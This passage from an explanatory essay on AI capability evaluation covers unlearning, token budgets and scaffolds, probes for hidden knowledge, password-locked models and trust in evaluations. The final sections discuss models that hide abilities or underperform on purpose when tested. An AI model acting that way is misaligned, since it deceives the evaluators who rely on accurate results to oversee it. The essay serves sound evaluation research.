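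For each target, the researchers looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every derivation of it. Recall is the share of such a set that the model lost, using whichever set gives the highest share. They also measured how many of the other facts the model kept. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the target answer less likely. It could remove the target without much damage to other facts, but no method reached 80% on both measures. The best result at 80% recall kept 77% of the other facts, so the model lost roughly 160 of them in trying to remove one. Even 80% recall is a lenient standard, because by Wu and colleagues' definition the target remains derivable whenever recall is below 100%.

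Real facts support each other less neatly. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, took 200 facts that Llama 3 8B already knew and 200 that Qwen 2.5 7B knew, all from a database built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they collected related facts that the model still affirmed with enough confidence and that connected the two ends of the target in at most three steps. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the target. If *J* is the rating before unlearning and *J*′ the rating afterwards, the effectiveness score is the average of

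(*J* − *J*′) ÷ *J*.

A score of 1 means that the target is no longer inferable, and 0 means that nothing changed. For comparison, the researchers calculated a direct score, for which o4-mini saw only the model's confidence in the target itself. These are some of the results:

| Model and unlearning method | Direct score | Score with related facts | Answers about neighbouring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
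| Qwen, NPO | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Llama, NPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Qwen, SCRUB | 0.91 | 0.78 | 72% |
| Llama, SCRUB | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |

In most settings, the score fell by at least 20% once o4-mini could use the related facts. The last row shows another weakness of direct questions. Llama appeared to have lost the target almost completely, but most of its answers about neighbouring facts had also changed, so the unlearning had affected far more than the target.

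Some of o4-mini's inferences went beyond what the facts established. In one case, a model no longer affirmed that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Those two facts make it likely that the firm designed the building, but they don't prove it. o4-mini may also have already known the answer, although Wei and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found no sign that it had used outside knowledge. o4-mini's ratings also correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

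Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts as well. They worked with two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each. They chose facts that the model could reach by many routes, about 30 on average. Their score measures how much unlearning weakened the routes. A route counts as fully broken if the model now gets any fact on it wrong, and otherwise the score depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact fell. With one of their five unlearning methods, they got these results:

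| What they removed | Qwen: routes weakened | Qwen: neighbouring answers unchanged | Gemma: routes weakened | Gemma: neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| The target and every supporting fact they found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| The target and a small set of facts that blocks every route they found | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The other four methods weakened Qwen's routes by about 0.8 even when Wang and colleagues removed only the target fact, so training against a fact can also weaken the model's knowledge of related facts. But when the researchers used fine-tuning that leaves most of the model fixed, three of the five methods made Qwen more confident about the routes than before.

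Removing a well-chosen set of facts was a good compromise for Qwen but worked less well for Gemma. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues could not block routes their search had missed. The search found 1,376 usable routes for Gemma, while a search of all the facts they had extracted from the books found 2,794. An average of 0.88 is also less reassuring than it sounds when there are about 30 routes, because one intact route is enough to recover the fact.

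None of these three studies tested whether the unlearned model could derive the missing fact. Wu and colleagues applied fixed rules, Wei and colleagues relied on o4-mini, and Wang and colleagues measured confidence in the facts along each route. These methods are enough if the worry is that a user will combine the facts, since anyone can work out that two children of the same father are siblings. In that case, an evaluator should ask about the supporting facts. If combining them takes expertise that the user lacks, the evaluator also has to test whether the model can do it. This means letting the model reason in writing, and giving it tasks that depend on the fact as well as asking for the fact directly. The model may do worse than o4-mini did, but it may also use routes that the evaluator didn't list.

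## How much do scaffolds and token budgets change the score?

The Taylor Swift question takes two inferences, but breaking into a company's computer network can take dozens, many of which depend on earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, simulates such an attack in an exercise called The Last Ones. An agent (a model that uses tools over many turns through a scaffold) has to explore the network, find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

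### How a budget or a scaffold stops the chain

Suppose an agent gets each of the 32 steps right 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete the attack in about 52% of attempts (0.98³²). If it notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes, it gets each step right 99.8% of the time and completes the attack in about 94% of attempts. But checking and fixing take tokens. If each step uses 700,000 tokens on average, a budget of 20 million runs out during the 29th step. The evaluator records a failure, although the agent may have been able to make the remaining inferences.

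In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it used up its budget before writing anything. With twice the limit, it passed 32 of 62. The task text mentioned the budget, so reading a larger number might itself have changed how the agent worked. To check this, the researchers left the old number in the text and enforced the new limit. The agent passed all four of these runs, compared with one of eight on the same two tasks under the old limit. Four runs are not many, but they suggest that the limit itself mattered more than the number the agent read.

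A scaffold can also stop the chain by controlling what the model sees on each turn. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold has to drop or shorten some of the text. If it deletes the oldest turns, a password from step 4 may be gone by step 20, when the agent needs it. Many scaffolds instead use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns, but this helps only if the summary includes the password.

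### Capability as a curve

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, run alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. In each of AISI's narrow tasks, the agent must break into one system and find a hidden piece of text. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the last. A run with the full budget cost only about $10 on average, but testing becomes expensive because it involves running many tasks several times each.

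AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and can't tell exactly how much the scaffold contributed. The 8% is also only about six tasks, if the suite had the 71 tasks that AISI's researchers list in a later paper.

In that paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to other subjects. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold, and added existing results from the narrow cyber tasks and The Last Ones. Instead of a single score, they calculated a curve:

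*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ* · [*κᵢ* ≤ *t*]

Here *N* is the number of runs, *sᵢ* is the best score that run *i* reached, and *κᵢ* is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The bracket is 1 if the run reached it within *t* tokens and 0 otherwise. If the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with that scaffold.

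The table shows how much the average score rose from each benchmark's usual budget to the largest budget the researchers tried. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
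| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering were small, but their size depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Someone could use these results to argue that budgets matter a lot in software engineering or that they hardly matter, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve. Few people do, and of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked that reported scores on the five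 benchmarks, such as papers and developers' announcements, 42 gave no token budget.

Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved more of the hard tasks, and more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens for a given task. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the difference between old and new models.

The lower part of a curve may be slightly too low, because a model that knows its limit in advance may plan for it, as with written reasoning. The power-electronics study found no sign that the stated budget mattered, but its agent had far less room to plan.

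### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses capability as a length of time. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, AISI fits a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Such a curve usually has the form

*p*(*h*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *h*)),

where *h* is the human time and *p* is the chance of success. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives log *h* = (*a* − ln 4) ÷ *b*. To estimate the horizon for a smaller budget, AISI treats a success that came after the budget ran out as a failure.

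The estimated frontier horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These changes are large given that only 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and the formula helps explain why. If *b* is small, so that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest improvement in success rates moves the 80% point a long way. The 14-hour estimate probably also depends heavily on a few long tasks.

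Small budgets affect the horizon so much because they cut off the longest tasks first. AISI compared human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed on 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR and 78 of its own. The tokens needed grew as human time to a power of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

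The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If steepness is measured in doublings per month, the doubling time is nearly 40% shorter at the larger budget. Neither trend is right for every purpose, since an attacker with little money may not be able to afford many attempts at the larger budget.

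### Why feedback matters

All six models' scores on HealthBench levelled off within its usual budget of 16,000 tokens. The benchmark gives a model a medical conversation to answer, and another model grades the reply using criteria written by doctors. The model being tested has no patient to examine and no tools, so using another million tokens gives it no new evidence about whether its reply is good. In a cyber task, by contrast, an agent can try a stolen password and revise its plan if the password doesn't work.

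This explanation seems right, but there are others. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that models may lack some of the medical knowledge, that the grader may not recognise better answers, or that the scaffold may not suit the task.

They tested feedback more directly by letting models submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Correctness feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. In two of these, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the model can run code to check its own work, so the feedback may add less.

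Telling a model that its answer is wrong gives it information that a user with the same question would rarely have. Even in the condition without feedback, a run counted as successful if any of its answers was correct, so the higher scores show that a model can produce the right answer, but not that it can recognise which answer is right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

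Evaluators can also divide the tokens among separate attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt solved it, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the scores of three of the newer models fell. Ten short attempts help when a model can answer a question quickly but unreliably, but not when every attempt runs out of tokens before the deciding step.

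### Three scaffolds on the same questions

McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold throughout. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that involve web search, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question.

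In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, it takes separate roles to plan the work, carry it out and review progress. In planner-then-executor, it writes a plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Some runs ended because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the evaluation software couldn't read. Starace's primary analysis counts these runs as wrong answers, and another analysis excludes them. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold on Level 2, in percentage points.

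| Model | Primary analysis | Without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Without the faulty runs, Opus 4.7 got 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 points. The primary figure of 14 points is probably too low, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds that use plans. But 28 may be too high. The fault occurred when the model tried to fetch web pages, and if this happened more often on hard questions, excluding those runs left an easier set of questions.

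ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. For Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct across both levels, so the difference in tools, rather than in planning, could explain much of the gap.

Starace worked alone and finished 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, leaving 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. He also ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to his original plan. This may have exaggerated the benefit of planning scaffolds, since they make a model write out steps it might otherwise have written in its chain of thought. The study is still good evidence that changing the scaffold and tools can move a score by more than ten points, but weak evidence about how much of that change is due to the scaffold's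 structure.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. When the faulty runs are excluded, this held for the three Claude models on Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not on Level 2. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models varied less between scaffolds when the pass mark was 0.8, but there was little relationship between a model's strength and its variation when a pass required full credit.

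### One model with two scores

The best score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published both scores on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

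ARC Prize calls the scaffolds "harnesses". Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the history gets too long. These are some of the scores at different reasoning settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
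| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off writes more of its thinking in its notes, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

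OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. If the model inferred on its third move that a red square opens a door, but didn't put this in its notes, it would have to infer it again before it could plan a route through the door. With its reasoning retained and compaction turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

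Both the 62.7% and the 99.9% scores measure the model together with a scaffold. The scaffold behind the lower score is simple but not neutral, because it discards the model's reasoning between moves, while a person playing these games remembers her own thoughts. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it.

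The 99.9% score seems more informative about what Astra can infer. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some set of background conditions, and the Provider Adapter preserves conclusions the model reached itself. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

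Models should be compared using the same scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake itself. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

Whether the scaffold matters more than the model depends on which scaffolds and models an evaluator compares. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another. On a different leaderboard with a standard scaffold, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between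 scaffolds across many benchmarks. That ratio will be high if the models differ greatly in strength and low if they are all close to the frontier. A customer choosing between the leading models is usually comparing models of similar strength, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on a benchmark.

### When the scaffold makes the inference

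A sceptic could object that a generous scaffold may do the reasoning for the model, as Meng and colleagues partly did when they gave Gemma the right sub-questions. If a scaffold split every question about Nobel laureates into one about a birth year and one about a prize, the model would only have to recall two facts.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a benchmark called ComtradeBench. It requires an agent to collect trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails, repeats records and mixes in rows of totals. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing left to decide. The scoring program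 was also faulty, because it checked only the form of the submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

The researchers then made the models responsible for these decisions and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models that had been almost indistinguishable now scored between 0.974, for Claude Fable 5, and zero, for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed to distinguish the models. In another comparison, of seven models, correcting only the scoring left them all tied because the scaffold still made these decisions for them.

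Zhang and colleagues state a condition for reading an agent's score as a capability of the model:

*D*(claimed) ⊆ *D*(model)

The scaffold must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. An evaluator can check this by listing the inferences her conclusion is about and determining whether the model or the scaffold makes each one. She can run the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model. If the script scores nearly as well, the score is weak evidence of the model's ability. She can also return decisions to the model one at a time and see when the score falls. For the Nobel scaffold, this would mean giving the model the whole question and letting it choose what to look up.

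A fall in the score can have more than one cause. In the new version of ComtradeBench, a model also had to write out all the cleaned records, so a score of zero might reflect trouble copying a long list rather than a bad decision. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two with a version in which the scaffold did the copying and the model only decided whether to retry a failed request or skip it. The models never skipped in 120 runs, so the test couldn't show whether they had worked out that retrying was best or would have retried regardless.

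If the scaffold has to make some of the decisions, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the score as the performance of the whole system. This score may be more useful for assessing risk. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats tools, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers as ways a malicious user might get more out of a model. An attack does the same harm whether the model or a script made the deciding inference. But an evaluator who wants to predict what the model will do on a new task needs to know which of them made it, because nobody has written a script for that task.

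## When does a wrong answer show that a model cannot draw an inference?

A model that names the wrong laureate for the year of Taylor Swift's birth may be unable to combine the two facts, or it may have failed because of something else about the question, such as its format. An open question requires the model to produce the name Camilo José Cela, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to pick Cela over Octavio Paz and the other options. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can require even less, by checking only whether the model gives Cela a higher probability than the alternatives. All three formats test the same inference, but a model can fail the first and pass the other two.

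### Easier and harder ways to ask

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists use "task demands" to mean the parts of a test that are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability they want to measure. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether such demands reduce the performance of small models more than that of large ones.

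The researchers used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. One comparison used number puzzles and trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. The model either had to write the answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. In the other comparison, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. They did much the same with the last word of a passage.

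Models generally did better in the easier format, and the gap between formats tended to shrink as models got larger. This relationship between gap and size was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model throughout its training, using the number puzzles and the last-word task. Its abilities showed up earlier in the easier format.

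Guessing may explain part of the pattern. Hu and Frank measured most of the gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the rate of success divided by the rate of failure. A weak model might get 50% when it chooses between two answers and 2% when it has to write one, while a strong model gets 95% and 90%. The weak model's gap would be 3.9 on this scale and the strong model's 0.7, even if the weak model was only guessing and the harder format hid no ability. On the trick questions, small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the intuitive one, but gave some other, unusual answer a higher probability than both. A test with only the correct and intuitive answers as options would also credit these models with solving a problem they would get wrong if they had to write the answer.

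The language tasks don't have this weakness. Both formats of the grammar task were a choice between two sentences. In the last-word task, the researchers compared the probability of the same word with and without a question around the passage. The gap between formats shrank with model size in both tasks, although the grammar result was only just significant and two of the five model families did not show it. The last-word task is therefore the best evidence that a harder format penalises small models more.

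These were base models from early 2024 or before. Models trained to follow instructions should have less trouble understanding what a question asks, but the format can still cause errors in much larger models, as when the list of animals ruined Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score in Baherwani and colleagues' tests. Instruction-trained models can also be better at recognising a right answer than at producing it.

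### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much a model knows that its answers don't reveal. They define knowledge by ranking. For one question, they collect plausible answers, form every pair of a right answer and a wrong one, and calculate the share of pairs in which some scoring method puts the right answer higher:

*K* = (pairs ranked correctly) ÷ (all pairs)

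An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one can use the vectors inside the model. If an internal method ranks answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

They tried three external methods. The first used the probability that the model would produce an answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third showed the model the answer and used the probability that the model would call it true. The internal method was a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's vectors. This probe used the model's vector for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer was right.

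One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
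| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, although anyone who asked Gemma this question would probably get the answer "BMW" and conclude that it didn't know.

Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer by hand if it had not come up. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external method ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so models differ a good deal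 in how much of their knowledge they express.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if we also require that the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. When an event fails to happen in 1,000 independent tries, we can normally be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.3%. An evaluator could apply this limit to how often the model gives the true answer to a question in the 9%, but she would be wrong to add that the model lacks the fact.

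Gekhman and colleagues collected short answers without written reasoning. A later study by Gekhman and others found that written reasoning can help models recall facts, so models may be able to express some of this hidden knowledge if they can reason before answering.

### Does the probe find the knowledge or supply it?

The probe can't have learned from its training questions that Volvo Buses makes the B58. The researchers trained it on a separate set of about 2,000 questions and made sure that these did not give away the facts in the test. Otherwise, the probe could have learned the answers itself, even if the model never knew them. The probe is also very simple. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results.

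The probe could have learned what right answers tend to look like. Big record labels release more records than small ones, so a probe that favoured big labels would do better than chance without using anything the model knows about a particular record. This shortcut is still possible, but it is less useful than it would be with random wrong answers, because the study compares answers to the same question and takes the wrong ones from the model's own attempts. An evaluator could check for it by training a probe on the answers alone, without the questions, much as Balesni and colleagues used incomplete questions to check for guessing. If that probe did nearly as well, the original probe's success would be weak evidence of knowledge.

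The probe's top-ranked answer was sometimes one that the model never gives. A probe that detected only which answers the model is likely to give would rank such an answer near the bottom. This seems to me the best reason in the study to think that the probe was detecting something about the truth of the answer. Its training might still have encouraged it to detect only likelihood, because the right answers in it were the model's own first choices and the wrong ones came from more random sampling.

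Even a perfect probe would be weaker evidence about inference than about facts. The probe reads the model's vector after the model has processed the candidate answer. With "Cela" in the text, a model could retrieve the years of Cela's prize and Swift's birth at the same time and compare them. To answer the open question, it has to find Swift's birth year first and then use it to find the laureate, and models are much worse at lookups when one depends on the result of another. A probe that ranked Cela first would show that the model can check the conclusion, which is easier than reaching it.

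### Fine-tuning as a stronger test

A little further training may bring out an ability that no prompt does. To find out how well this works, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. *Password-locked models* (2023) proposed making such models on purpose. It predicted that prompting would badly underestimate their abilities, that training with rewards sometimes would too, and that training on good demonstrations could not underestimate them by much.

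Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this more fully in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters to write good code when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor code of a much smaller model. They made similar models for mathematics, explaining the mistakes in a program, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

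On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU demonstration is a single letter, which is easy to memorise and gives the model little information about how well it should be answering, while a whole program gives it a lot.

Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, usually even when each area had its own password. However, training on a kind of problem that the researchers had never deliberately locked did little for the locked ones. The locking had spread to this new kind of problem as well, so the weak effect was not due to the model already doing its best on it.

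Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less of the locked ability. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B as demonstrations, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they were with the password, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Given their results, this method could have underestimated Claude 3's capabilities.

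When nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can check answers, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at mathematics and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

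These experiments probably make fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of their models to be good at the task, so the hidden ability was easy to recover, and a naturally hidden one might be harder. They tested this with a toy task in which small models apply a series of functions to four digits and write out each result. Models that had hidden half of the 32 functions from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover them as models that had learned to hide them later, though the number was still small.

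### Has the training revealed the ability or taught it?

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that fails two-hop questions and then passes after training on thousands of them may have learned the skill from that training. Prompts raise the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not a reasonable way to show that a model can translate French words.

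The amount of training needed gives a clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement. Before each training example, the evaluator records how surprising the model finds the right answer, in bits. (An answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2.) She adds these up over all *n* examples and subtracts what the finished model would need for *n* new ones:

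EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* · *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The result, the excess description length, is roughly how much useful information the model learned from the training data.

Suppose two models both need 10 bits for the first answer and 1 bit per answer after training on 100 examples. One drops to 1 bit after the first example, for a total of 10 + 99 = 109 bits and an EDL of 9. The other improves steadily across all 100 examples, for a total of about 550 bits and an EDL of about 450. Although both start and finish at the same level, the first seems to have needed only a hint and the second much more teaching.

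A hint is enough when the model already has the right rule but doesn't know which rule to apply. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply is wanted. But a model can't learn a skill made of many separate parts from one example. If a task needs 50 facts that the model lacks, and each training example contains one of them at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see all 50.

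The paper illustrates its argument with simplified models of learning and gives no number of bits at which revealing an ability becomes teaching it. Experiments support the general idea. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already had the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, which seems too little to hold a whole new skill.

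A large jump in the score is a much poorer clue. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show why with the standard formula for reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a right answer by

e^(1/*β*),

where *β* sets how strongly the training holds the model back. With *β* at 0.1, the odds rise about 22,000-fold. A model that was right once in 10,000 attempts would then be right about 69% of the time, although it could already produce every one of those answers.

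Real training can reward such answers only after the model has sampled them, so the answers that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples would probably not have been rewarded. Li and Liu therefore count a behaviour as within a model's reach only relative to a budget for sampling, search and training. An answer that turns up once in 5,000 attempts is within reach for an evaluator who makes 50,000 attempts but not for one who makes 100. Their line between revealing and creating an ability is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but it reflects what an evaluator can observe.

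### When can an evaluator trust a failure?

Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, sets out what an evaluator has to assume for each type of test. An evaluator who only prompts the model has to assume that it isn't gaming the test. One who uses reinforcement learning has to assume that the model doesn't avoid attempts that would earn a reward. One who trains the model on demonstrations drawn at random from the same set as the test questions has to assume only that it can't interfere with its own training. Hubinger expects that last assumption to hold until models are well beyond human ability. He adds a fourth type of test, based on understanding what happens inside the model, but doesn't specify its key assumption.

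His conditions are about deliberate underperformance, in which a model does worse than it could because it is being tested. Prompting alone can't rule this out, so an evaluator who relies on prompting needs separate evidence that the model is trying.

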